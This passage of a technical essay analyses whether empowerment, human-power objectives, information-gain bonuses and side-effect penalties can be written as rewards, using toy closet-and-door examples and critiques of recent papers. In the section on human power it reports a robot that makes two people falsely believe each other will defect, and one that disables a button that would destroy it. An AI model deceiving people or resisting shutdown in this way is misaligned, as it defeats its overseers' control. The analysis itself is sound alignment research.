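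Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose that in the closet with the opening door, each of the agent's two actions has the other's effect 10% of the time. The observation then leaves about 0.47 bits of doubt about which action the agent tried to take, so its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. The number of reachable states doesn't change, because the agent can still reach both rooms. Empowerment also distinguishes the two doors that give the same reachable set. A door that opens on 99 tries out of 100 gives the agent in the closet about 0.96 bits of empowerment, and one that opens on 1 try out of 100 gives it about 0.005.

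With noise, the best probabilities are often unequal. The usual way to find them is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Salge and colleagues describe. A closet door that opens on half of all tries is an example of noise.

1. Start with equal probabilities for standing still and trying the door. The agent then ends up in the hall with probability 1/4.
2. For each action, compare the probability of each result under that action with its overall probability, and average the logarithm of the ratio. Standing still scores 0.42 bits and trying the door scores 0.21.
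3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of trying the door falls to about 46%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

They settle at 40% for trying the door. Both actions then score about 0.32 bits, which is the empowerment.

Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. If the agent can't tell the closet from the garden in the dark, one step from the hall has only two distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment there is 1 bit instead of 1.58. When states are continuous, the number of distinguishable outcomes could be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) therefore adds noise to the sensor and treats the effects of actions as linear. It then uses a method called water-filling to divide a limited amount of action power among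 the directions in which the agent can push the system.

### A maximum the agent need not act out

Once we fix the transition function, the sensor and the number of steps, each state has a single empowerment value. Salge and colleagues call empowerment a "pseudo-utility". In Skalse and Abate's terms it is a modal reward, so in any one known environment an ordinary Markov reward can replace it.

Unlike the entropy of visits, empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The maximum is over p(a), which describes how the agent *could* choose, and we can calculate it before the agent does anything. In the hall, the maximum comes from choosing each of the three actions with probability 1/3. An agent that actually behaved this way in environment 1 would eventually lock itself in the closet and get no reward from then on. If one-step empowerment is the reward and γ is 0.9, the best policy is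 to stand still in the hall forever, which earns 1.58 bits per step and about 15.8 bits in total after discounting.

As with the original house objective, no single utility over trajectories can replace this reward in both houses. If the closet door opens, entering the closet and staying there is worth about 10.6, the same as entering the garden and staying there. If the door latches, the same closet trajectory is worth only 1.58. Again, a single utility works if the outcome includes the transition function as well as the trajectory.

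### A switch of unknown polarity

An agent that doesn't know the transition function needs a rule for combining the possible ones. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, and the agent thinks "up" is equally likely to turn the lamp on or off. If it knew which, it would have 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp in either case.

Calculating empowerment for each wiring and then averaging gives 1 bit. Averaging the wirings first gives a model in which "up" and "down" each turn the lamp on half the time, so the agent's choice doesn't affect the lamp and its empowerment is 0.

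Only the second version rewards the agent for learning the polarity. If the agent tries the switch once, its reward under the second version is 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9. If it never touches the switch, its total is 0. Under the first version, its total is 10 either way.

The second version can never exceed the first. To see this, fix the action probabilities p(a), and suppose that chance picks the model τ independently of the action. An observer who sees the result and also knows τ learns Σ p(τ) I_τ(A; S′) bits about the action on average, where I_τ is the mutual information under τ. An observer who sees only the result can't learn more than that. What the second observer learns is the mutual information under the averaged model, so averaging models can only lower mutual information. In other words, mutual information is convex in the channel.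 Since this holds for every p(a),

Emp(s, Σ p(τ) τ) ≤ max Σ p(τ) I_τ(A; S′) ≤ Σ p(τ) Emp(s, τ).

The last step holds because the right-hand side can use different action probabilities for each model, while the middle term must use the same probabilities for every model. Salge and colleagues give a version of this inequality for an agent unsure which state the world is in.

Convexity also explains why learning is rewarded. An agent's beliefs after an observation equal, on average, its beliefs now. Expected empowerment is linear in these beliefs, so at any given state its average value is the same before and after the observation. The empowerment of the averaged model is convex in the beliefs, so its average value can rise but can't fall.

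Learning can still be useful as a means of increasing expected empowerment. An agent that doesn't know which of two closets latches has a reason to find out before it enters one. But it has no reason to learn the polarity of a switch that it will control equally well either way. This fits Salge and colleagues' remark that empowerment isn't designed to make agents explore, and that an agent with high empowerment in a poorly known environment is already doing well by that measure.

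The averaged model also has a drawback, since it treats ignorance like noise. An agent that is 90% sure of the wiring gets 0.53 bits, the same as one that knows the wiring but whose switch malfunctions 10% of the time. Only the first agent can fix its problem by trying the switch. For longer sequences, the result also depends on what one averages. If the agent sets the switch twice and sees the lamp both times, it has 1 bit even before it knows the wiring, because it can decide whether the lamp changes. Averaging each step separately would give 0.

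With a fixed prior, both versions are utilities over histories, because the history determines the agent's beliefs. If the same function has to work for every prior, outcomes for expected empowerment need to include only the transition function and the trajectory, but outcomes for the averaged model must also include the agent's belief state. For example, in the run where the agent never touches the switch, an agent certain of either wiring gets 10, and an agent with a 50% prior gets 0. If the value depended only on the wiring and the run, the uncertain agent would get the average of 10 and 10, which is 10. The reward for the averaged model is therefore a function of state and belief.

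### Estimating empowerment with a decoder

Calculating empowerment exactly is slow outside small examples. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has to sample the results of actions while repeatedly adjusting the actions' probabilities, which is too much computation for a robot to do as it moves.

A common alternative trains a decoder q, which guesses from the result which actions the agent took. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, give the resulting "variational" estimate, which for a sequence of actions z and a result s′ is the average of

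log q(z | s′) − log p(z).

This average equals the mutual information if the decoder gives the exact probability of each sequence given the result. Otherwise it is lower, by an amount that measures the decoder's error. The average is therefore a lower bound on empowerment, and equals empowerment only when the decoder is exact and p(z) maximizes the mutual information.

For example, an agent in the closet with the opening door has 1 bit of empowerment. If it chooses its two actions equally often and the decoder gives the correct one a probability of 90%, the estimate is 0.85 bits. An untrained decoder that gives each action 50% yields 0 bits, and one that gives the correct action only 10% yields −2.3 bits.

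A reward based on this estimate depends on both the state and how much the decoder has learned. It can behave like the empowerment of the averaged model, since the estimate for the lamp starts at 0 and rises to 1 bit as the decoder learns the wiring. But it can also be low in a room where the agent has plenty of control, because the decoder has had little training there.

### Do universal agents maximize empowerment?

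Hayashi and Takahashi use the variational formula to argue that an ordinary reward maximizer already maximizes empowerment. They study AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which assigns a prior probability to every computable environment and maximizes expected reward. If they were right, an ideal agent, at least, would maximize empowerment whatever its reward.

They work with Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions instead of searching through every plan. They add a penalty for the distance between the optimal policy π* and the agent's prediction of its own policy, ζ. They then write variational empowerment as true empowerment minus the decoder's error, and replace the exact decoder with π* and the learned one with ζ. This turns the decoder's error into the distance between the two policies. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the distance shrinks to 0, so they conclude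 that the agent has maximized variational empowerment.

But shrinking the error makes the estimate accurate without making the estimated quantity large. Suppose an agent in environment 1 gets a reward of 1 for each step in the closet and no penalty for being locked in. The optimal agent goes in and stays. In time it predicts its own behavior perfectly, so the distance is 0, but its empowerment is also 0 forever.

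The substitution is also doubtful because a decoder infers which actions led to a result, while a policy chooses actions based on the history so far. Histories in this framework also include the agent's own actions, so an exact decoder could read them off even if the agent controlled nothing else.

Hayashi and Takahashi note that setting the penalty's weight to 0 recovers the original Self-AIXI, and they report no experiments. They are right that an agent with an added empowerment bonus would prefer states with more control when rewards are equal. Agents that maximize reward may also often seek control as a means to reward, but the closet example shows that they don't always do so.

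### Rewarding a robot for what people can do

Some researchers want AI systems to preserve people's options rather than their own. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a reward for a robot that doesn't know what the people around it want. For each person h and each possible goal g, V(s, g) is the probability that h would reach g from state s if that were her goal. The robot estimates it from a model of human behavior and from its own policy. The person's power in bits is

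W(s) = log₂ X(s), where X(s) = Σ V(s, g)^ζ, summed over her possible goals.

If she can reach any of k goals for sure, W is log₂ k. With ζ above 1, reliable options count for more. At the suggested value of 2, two sure options give X = 2, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives only 4 × (½)² = 1. The robot's reward at each step is

−(Σ X(s)^(−ξ))^η, summed over people,

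and it aims for a high discounted total.

V depends on what the robot itself will do, so this is not a Markov reward, even though it looks like one. Suppose a person in the hall may want to go to the closet or to the garden, and both doors are locked. The robot can open only one and must act before she says which she wants. If it always opens the same door, she can reach the place behind that door for sure and the other not at all, so X is 1. If it tosses a coin, she has a 50% chance of reaching each, and X is ½. With ξ and η equal to 1, the reward before the door opens is −1 if the robot always opens the same door and −2 if it tosses a coin. Everything afterwards is worth the same in every case.

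The coin ranks worst here and best under the entropy of visits, but the same argument shows that no utility over trajectories can produce this ranking, even in a single known environment.

The robot's decision rule doesn't account for this difference, however. It compares actions only by what comes after them, so it rates both doors equally. Heitzig and Potham make the robot choose randomly among similarly good actions, to avoid over-optimizing an imperfect measure, so it would toss the coin.

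Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar objective from axioms about how to combine power across goals, people and time:

| What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|
| How well a person can attain a goal | C = 1 if the goal holds now, otherwise γ_h times the expected C at the next step |
| One person's power | I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over goals |
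| Everyone's power now | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people |
| Long-term power | L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γ_r^t · 2^(−ηP))^ρ, with the inner sum over steps t |

If we hold P fixed for each state, L ranks policies in the same order as the expected value of −(Σ γ_r^t · 2^(−ηP))^ρ. This is a utility over trajectories for any positive ρ. It reduces to a reward at each step, −2^(−ηP), only when ρ is 1. But C again depends on the robot's policy, so P isn't fixed.

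The formula for P strongly protects people with little power. When ξ = 1, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to another person who starts at 1 bit.

### Human power and channel capacity

If a fully rational person's possible goals are the possible results of a single choice and ζ is 1, her power is at least as large as her empowerment. For example, the clumsy agent has 0.53 bits of empowerment and log₂(0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85 bits of power. The inequality can fail for people who make mistakes in choosing, because those mistakes reduce their power but not their empowerment.

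The unknown switch shows another difference between empowerment and power. Suppose a person chooses whether a robot does task A or task B by pressing one of two unlabeled buttons. The robot knows what each button does, and by its own model the person has 1 bit of empowerment. But she can only guess, so she gets the task she wants half the time, and with ζ at 2 her power is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a rational person has 1 bit of power. The robot therefore has a reason to tell her how the buttons work.

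The measure is also highest when a person has a moderate number of options. If β measures how reliably she picks the best one, the measure peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2. A robot that maximized her channel capacity would instead offer as many options as it could.

A person's mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. If the person errs 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, the robot asks twice before obeying under the 2025 formula and once under the 2026 formula. The later formula also discounts for the wait before the first attempt succeeds, so it penalizes each extra question more.

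Some of the incentives are less welcome. In one 2025 example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If they predict each other correctly, one cooperates and reaches her goal a third of the time, while the other defects and always reaches hers. The robot can make each believe that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and each succeeds three quarters of the time, which raises the robot's reward from −10 to about −3.6 (with ζ at 2 and ξ and η at 1). In a 2026 example, the robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It leaves a pause button working unless people are too likely to press the button or depend too much on the robot's help.

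The experimental evidence is thin. In the 2025 paper, a robot shared a small gridworld with one person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot wasn't given her target square, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. But the experiment used a single layout and a simulated person, and opening the door was the obvious way to increase the number of squares she could reach. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove results about toy models and leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

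## Can information gain be written as a reward over beliefs?

Suppose a designer wants a robot to find out whether the closet door latches, regardless of how the answer is used. The states and actions in a trajectory don't show what the robot has learned. Adding the transition function doesn't help, since two robots can do the same things in the same house and end up with different beliefs about the door. Information gain depends only on the agent's beliefs, while the empowerment of an averaged model depended only partly on them.

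### Belief states

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state. After each action it receives an observation o, whose probability P(o | s′) depends on the new state s′. The agent's belief state b gives a probability b(s) to each state. When the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ τ(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over s.

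The sum predicts the next state from the old belief, and the first factor favors states that fit the observation.

The belief state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so we can treat beliefs as the states of a new Markov decision process. In this process, which Wei (2024) describes in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, the next belief is random only because the next observation is, since the belief update is deterministic. The reward for taking action a with belief b is the average reward over the states the agent might be in, weighted by their probabilities, Σ b(s)R(s, a).

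This average is linear in b, but measures of certainty are not. The usual measure, negative entropy, is 0 if an agent is sure that a closet door latches or sure that it doesn't, and −1 bit if the agent is at 50/50. A reward on hidden states that is 0 whether the door latches or opens must also average 0 at 50/50, so no reward on hidden states alone can favor being sure.

Now let the agent in the hall rattle the door before going in. The sound correctly indicates the type of door 90% of the time. An agent that starts at 50/50 ends up 90% sure one way or the other, with an entropy of

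−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The expected information gain is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A second, independent rattle adds only 0.21 bits on average. The two sounds agree 82% of the time, which leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise they cancel out and return the agent to 50/50. Rewarding the agent for each rattle would be a poor substitute for rewarding it for information, since the tenth rattle would bring the same reward as the first.

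### Three translations

The most direct translation is the ρ-POMDP, which Araya, Buffet and colleagues introduced in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010). Its reward ρ may be any function of the belief state, and ordinary POMDPs are the special case in which ρ is linear. With ρ = −H(b), an agent that never rattles the door gets −1 per step, and an agent that has rattled it once gets −0.47. Araya and colleagues show that if ρ is convex, the value function is convex too, so planners can approximate ρ with linear pieces and use methods close to the standard ones. Convexity also means that an observation never lowers the expected reward. But ρ doesn't have to be convex. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) mentions covert and privacy-preserving control, where designers want to increase uncertainty.

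A second translation uses the history of actions and observations. The prior and the observation probabilities turn each history h into a belief b_h, so U(h) = −H(b_h) is an ordinary utility over histories. As with the earlier utility for an agent unsure of its environment, a different prior needs a different U. Suppose the agent rattles the door once and it sounds latched. An agent that started at 50/50 has gained 0.53 bits of certainty. An agent that started with a 10% chance of a latch is now at 50/50 and has lost 0.53 bits. (It still expected to gain 0.21 bits beforehand, because the door was much more likely to sound free.)

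The third translation asks the agent what it thinks. After its tests, the agent reports a probability q for each type of door and receives log₂ q(s), where s is the actual type. If its belief is b, its expected score is

Σ b(s) log₂ q(s) = −H(b) − D(b, q),

where D(b, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of b from q, which is 0 if q equals b and positive otherwise. The agent therefore does best by reporting its actual belief. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. At 50/50 the best expected score is −1, and after one rattle it is −0.47, so the rattle is worth exactly 0.53 bits.

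This reward depends only on a hidden state and an action, so it fits an ordinary POMDP. The earlier argument against such rewards doesn't apply, because the agent can now choose its report. The expected score of each report is linear in b, and the maximum over all reports is −H(b). *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) approximates negative entropy by a finite set of tangents. Each tangent is the expected score of one report, so limiting the agent to a short list of reports gives the same approximation. In POMDPs with information rewards, such a report is called a "prediction action".

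| Translation | What the outcome must include besides rooms and moves | Does one function work for every prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on beliefs | The agent's belief at each step | Yes |
| Utility over histories | The agent's observations | No, the function has the prior built in |
| Scored report | The agent's report and the true type of door | Yes |

The scored report preserves less of the policy ordering than the other two. An agent that rattles the door five times and then reports 50/50 gets the same score, −1, as an agent that never touched it. The translation ranks agents correctly only when they all report what they believe, much as the utility for obeying a call ranked agents correctly only when they all obeyed as well as they could.

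### Confident and wrong

The three translations agree about what an agent should do by its own lights. They can disagree about how well it has done if its prior or its model of the test is wrong. Suppose the sound of the door is in fact pure noise, but the agent still trusts it 90%:

| What the agent does | Negative entropy of its belief | Average score of its report |
|---|---|---|
| Never rattles the door | −1 | −1 |
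| Rattles, and the sound is right 90% of the time | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Rattles, and the sound is noise | −0.47 | −1.74 |

An agent that plans with the wrong model will rattle the door under any of these objectives, since it expects to gain 0.53 bits. The objectives differ once the agent learns from the rewards it receives. It would learn from real scores that rattling makes its reports worse, while a reward on its own beliefs would keep rewarding it for false confidence. If training can also change how the agent updates its beliefs, the belief reward favors updates that leave it more certain than the evidence warrants. The utility over histories also rewards false confidence, because the wrong model is built into it, but the agent can't raise that utility by changing how it updates.

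A wrong prior can also stop the agent from testing the door. If the agent starts out 99% sure that the door opens, it has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty to remove, so information gain gives it almost no reason to test. If the door latches, the agent's report scores −6.6. With a prior of 100%, no test can change the agent's mind, and the belief reward is at its maximum from the start.

### Which measures of information fit a decision?

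Entropy is one of many measures for which a scored report works. The statistician Morris DeGroot showed in 1962 that a measure of uncertainty never rises on average after an observation, whatever the observation is, exactly when it is concave in the belief. Decision problems produce concave measures automatically. If an action a has utility u(a, s), the expected loss from not knowing the state is

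Σ b(s) max u(a, s) − max Σ b(s) u(a, s), with each maximum over actions.

The first term is linear in b. The second is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. Subtracting it from the first leaves a concave function that equals 0 at certainty. Conversely, given a concave measure that is 0 at certainty, we can treat the tangent lines of its negative as actions, as with entropy (apart from technicalities where some probabilities are 0).

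Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of uncertainty valid if it is the expected loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem, and a measure of information valid if it is the value of news in some decision problem. They characterize all the valid measures and prove that if the two come from the same problem, the expected reduction in uncertainty always equals the expected amount of information. For entropy, the matching measure of information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old. When the agent moved from a 10% chance of a latch to 50%, entropy rose by 0.53 bits, so the reduction in uncertainty was negative, but the divergence was a positive 0.74 bits. Both measures still average 0.21 bits over the possible sounds. An expected-utility maximizer can use either measure.

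Some natural objectives over beliefs can't be reproduced by scoring a report. Suppose the agent gets 1 if it is at least 95% sure whether the door is latched, and 0 otherwise. If it puts the chance of a latch at 4%, it is 96% sure there isn't one and already gets 1. If it rattles the door, there is a 13% chance that the door will sound latched, which would raise the probability of a latch to 27% and leave the agent with 0. So the agent would refuse to rattle the door even if there were no penalty for doing so. No decision problem gives anyone a reason to do that, because a decision maker can always ignore what she hears. The objective can still be written as a reward on beliefs or a utility over histories.

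Passing the test shows only that *some* decision problem fits the measure, and the agent may face a different one. In the original house, entering the closet and staying there is worth 9 × (1 − 2q), where q is the chance of a latch. Suppose the agent can rattle the door only once and, for simplicity, that this takes no time. If the agent starts with a 50% chance of a latch, the rattle is worth 3.6, because half the time the agent hears that the door is free and enters with an expected value of 7.2. If it starts with a 10% chance, the rattle still yields 0.21 bits but is worth nothing. Hearing a latch would raise that chance only to 50%, where entering is as good as staying out, so the agent may as well enter whatever it hears.

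*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that if only finitely many actions are worth considering, information that barely moves the prior is usually worthless. Entropy counts even the smallest change in belief, which fits someone who must report an exact probability. If the robot doesn't have to report anything, we can still score it by how well it would report, but then the outcome has to include its beliefs.

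### Learning how the environment works

In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the agent is uncertain about the environment itself. Each state combines the environment's current state with the whole history, and the transition probabilities are averages over possible environments, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. A policy for this process is a complete learning algorithm, since it specifies what to do after every possible experience. The best policy already gathers information whenever the expected gain in later reward outweighs the reward given up to get it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can eat, near a bush that has better food in 10% of worlds. The caterpillar should check the bush if it cares enough about future reward, since it can return to the weed if it finds nothing.

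Many practical learning algorithms don't plan this way, so designers add bonuses for curiosity, novelty or information gain. Lidayan and colleagues treat all these bonuses as reward shaping in the Bayes-adaptive process. They prove that a bonus is guaranteed to keep the best learning algorithm optimal if and only if it has the form γφ(h′) − φ(h), where φ is any function of the history. This extends Ng, Harada and Russell's result from states to histories.

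If φ is the agent's certainty, −H(b), the bonus for each step is H(b) − γH(b′), which equals the information gain only if γ is 1. With γ at 0.9, an agent that stays at 50/50 forever gets 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 1. An agent that rattles the door at once gets 0.58 for that step and 0.047 for every later one, for the same discounted total. Learning raises the bonus at first and lowers it afterwards, so the bonus can speed up learning without making knowledge an end in itself. Plain information gain with the same discount factor isn't shaping. It gives 0.53 for rattling now, 0.31 for rattling five steps from now and 0 for never rattling.

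With γ = 1, plain information gain does have the shaping form, but the bonuses may not cancel. The proof that they cancel sums them over an endless run, where discounting makes the last potential vanish. Lidayan and colleagues calculate that a term γᵏφ remains after a run of k steps. Without discounting, this term is the agent's certainty at the end of the run, and the total gain is the entropy of the first belief minus that of the last. The bonuses therefore make the agent prefer to end up certain. Eck, Soh and colleagues use potentials over belief states in planners that look only a few steps ahead. The leftover term helps these planners because it gives them a hint about which beliefs will later lead to high rewards.

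Another theorem covers the more common case of an algorithm that learns an ordinary policy over many episodes. If φ is bounded and never falls, it must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, any policy that maximizes the shaped return is close to optimal for the true return. Lidayan and colleagues name information gain as a natural example, but certainty can fall on a particular run, as it did for the agent that heard an unexpected latch. Using the highest certainty so far as φ would meet the condition. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length, and shorter ones need a correction when they end.

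Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the danger of other bonuses with a "noisy TV". The agent moves along a row of eight states with the reward at the far end. Near the start, it can watch a TV that moves it at random between two states. With a large enough bonus for prediction errors, the agent learned to watch TV forever, because the TV never became predictable. They then replaced the bonus with two shaping terms, one for unfamiliar states and one for the best accuracy the agent's model had reached so far. The agent explored better than it did without a bonus and learned to collect the reward.

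### Agents that only want to know

Laurent Orseau and colleagues designed agents whose only reward is knowledge. *Entropy-seeking* agents look for observations that they found improbable. The utility of a history h is −log₂ ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the probability that the agent's prior gives to the observations in h, given the actions it took. This resembles the reward −log₂ d(s) for visiting rare states, but unlike d, ξ depends only on the prior and not on the policy. So for a fixed prior, entropy-seeking agents maximize an expected utility over histories.

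According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), noise distracts these agents from finding out which environment they are in. In the rattle example, when the agent's belief about the door is 50/50, both sounds are equally likely, so either one earns it 1 bit. Only 0.53 bits are about the door, and the other 0.47 come from errors in the sound. A TV that shows random coin flips would earn the agent 1 bit per flip forever.

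*Information-seeking* agents maximize the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between their later and earlier beliefs about the environment, so the coin flips give them no reward. If no possible environment contains noise, the two designs coincide. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both are then strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that their shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero over time. An information-seeking agent can also run out of information to gain. If its initial uncertainty is 1 bit, it can't expect to gain more than 1 bit in its whole life.

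### Is expected free energy a reward in disguise?

Active inference is a theory of behavior from neuroscience, in which agents choose actions that minimize a quantity called expected free energy. In its most common form, each step contributes

−(expected log P̃(o)) − (expected information gain),

where P̃ is a distribution that gives preferred observations a higher probability. Its proponents present this as an alternative to maximizing reward. A critic could reply that log P̃(o) is just a reward under another name, since we can set P̃(o) proportional to exp(λR(o)) for any reward R. What remains after dividing by λ is the expected reward plus 1/λ times the information gain. The first part is linear in the belief, but the second is not.

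Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, examine when active inference and reward maximization lead to the same actions. They assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, and they let λ grow without limit so that only the highest reward matters. Standard active inference then maximizes reward when planning one step ahead, but not when planning further ahead. It rates an action by adding up weighted scores for every plan that begins with it, including plans the agent would later abandon. A recursive version called sophisticated inference counts only the best continuation, and it maximizes reward over any finite number of steps.

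When several plans tie for the highest reward, the agent picks the one with the most entropy in its future states. Da Costa and colleagues calculate this entropy for a fixed sequence of actions, so all of it comes from chance, and their description of the rule as leaving options open is misleading. A plan gains 1 bit of entropy from a trapdoor that drops the agent at random into one of two locked rooms, but none from standing in a hall where the agent could enter any room.

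If λ is finite and the agent sees the state, the recursive scheme's score for each step is a modal reward, as empowerment is. If states are hidden, the score is a reward over beliefs.

Another difference, Wei points out, is that standard active inference plans as if the agent will learn nothing on the way, although the agent does update its beliefs when it acts. Rattling a door has no practical value in such a plan, because the agent's beliefs are assumed to stay at 50/50 afterwards. The information bonus compensates for this. Wei proves that adding the bonus lowers an upper bound on how far the planner falls short of the best policy. But a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee better performance, and the proof assumes an information gain of at least 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) at every step. A yes-or-no question can't yield more than 1 bit, so the proof doesn't apply to the closet door.

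An agent using sophisticated inference plans for what it will learn, so it already values information as a means to reward. The information-gain bonus adds to this value, and Wei warns that the bonus can distract the agent from its task unless rewards are large enough.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, see the information-gain bonus as an advantage. They study tasks in which the agent makes observations at a cost and then commits to a final action, while the hidden state stays fixed. In these tasks, they prove, minimizing the recursive version of expected free energy is the same as solving a ρ-POMDP whose reward includes the expected information gain, measured in nats, with a weight of exactly 1. They extend the result to some tasks that mix observing with acting, and conclude that designers no longer have to tune the weight.

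The choice of reward units now seems to tune how much information gain counts. For the agent with a 10% chance of a latch, a single rattle yields 0.15 nats but has no value for its decision. If rattling lowers reward by 0.1, the agent rattles. If we multiply all rewards and penalties by 10, rattling lowers reward by 1 and the agent doesn't rattle. An expected-utility maximizer would make the same choice in both cases, because its utility is unique only up to scaling and shifting.

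In the experiments, the bonus helped most where planning on reward alone did badly. On one 8×8 grid, the success rate was 66.5% with the bonus and 2.5% without it. But both planners had the same short horizon, and a planner that looked further ahead would account for more of the practical value of information without the bonus. A bonus weight of 1 earned the most reward in two of five environments, and a weight of 0.5 did in the other three. Cooper and Velasquez acknowledge that a weight of 1 led the agent to explore too much in the simplest environment.

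In tasks where the agent observes and then commits, the hidden state never changes and there is no discounting, so the expected information gains add up to the entropy of the first belief minus the expected entropy of the last. Rewarding the agent with ln q(s) for reporting q when it commits has the same effect, apart from a constant. An agent that minimizes expected free energy in these tasks therefore gathers information exactly as a reward maximizer would if it were also scored on a final report of how likely it thought each answer was.

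## Can a penalty for lost options be written over actual trajectories?

Designers can also use options to limit the damage an agent does while pursuing another goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to carry a box across a room without breaking vases. If the agent is rewarded only for delivering the box, it has no reason to walk around a vase on the shortest path. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need one for everything else in the room. A more general penalty is for lost options, since breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach.

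Options can also disappear without the agent's help. Suppose someone is about to eat a plate of sushi. Afterwards no state that contains the sushi is reachable, so an agent with a reward for reachable states could gain by taking the plate away. Side-effect penalties therefore compare the agent's options with those it would have in a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. For each move from s to s′, the agent gets

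r(s, a) − β · d(s′; z)

where r is the reward for the task, z is the baseline state at that time and d measures the loss of options. The weight β determines how much the penalty counts against the task. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and with a suitable β the agent breaks the eggs but not the vase.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define d as *relative reachability*, the average over all states of how much less reachable each one is than from the baseline state:

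d(s; z) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(z, x) − R(s, x), 0), summed over all states x.

In the undiscounted version, R(s, x) is the highest probability with which any policy reaches x from s. Take the hall as the baseline state. An agent in the latched closet can't reach the hall or the garden, so the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. If the door opens, the agent can reach all three rooms and the penalty is 0. The discounted version also lowers R for every step the trip takes. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the penalty is about 0.63 if the closet is latched and 0.06 if the door opens. The agent still incurs a small penalty with the door open because reaching the hall or the garden takes longer from the closet than from the hall.

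An older measure, unreachability, depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage. Two vases give four states. Breaking one vase makes two of them unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 3/4.

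It also matters which states the agent can reach, not only how many. Suppose the first vase would have fallen and broken anyway, and the agent saves it but breaks the second. Two states are reachable either way, so the number of options and empowerment are unchanged. The relative reachability penalty is still 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the first vase is broken. Krakovna and colleagues likewise argue that penalizing drops in empowerment would miss the damage when an agent replaces one set of options with another of the same size.

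### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. The second is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The third, *stepwise inaction*, is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

In the house, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the first two baselines are the same. Suppose the agent enters the latched closet at once and stays. The first two baselines give a penalty of 2/3 at every step, for a discounted total of about 6.7. The stepwise baseline gives 2/3 only once, because after that doing nothing would also leave the agent in the closet. If each step in the closet earns 1, as before, staying there is worth 9. To keep the agent out, β must exceed 1.35 with the first two baselines and 13.5 with the third.

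Both penalties are closely related to N(s), the number of states reachable from s. In the house, the first two baselines give a penalty of 1 − N(s′)/3. The stepwise baseline gives (N(s) − N(s′))/3, a third of the undiscounted drop in N.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the baseline as a function b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t) of the starting state, the previous state and the time. Each baseline uses only some of these, which determines what the penalty needs:

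| Baseline | What the penalty depends on, besides the transition function | What to add to the state in one known environment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The current state and the starting state | Nothing, if the agent always starts in the same state |
| Inaction from the start | The current state and the state of a simulated run | The simulated state, or sometimes just a clock |
| Inaction at each step | The last transition | Nothing |

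With a known transition function and a fixed starting state, the first and third penalties are therefore ordinary Markov rewards. The second may not be, because the same state can receive different penalties at different times. For example, an empty plate is penalized if the person would not have started her sushi by then, but not if she would have finished it.

We can fix this by running the simulation alongside the agent and treating the pair of actual and simulated states as the state. The house then has up to nine states instead of three. If nothing in the environment is random, adding a clock to the actual state is enough, because the time determines the simulated state. A clock is also enough if the simulation has its own independent randomness, because we can replace the penalty with its average over simulated states at that time without changing any policy's score. It may not be enough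 if the simulation has to share the actual run's chance events. The same complication arises in defining harm.

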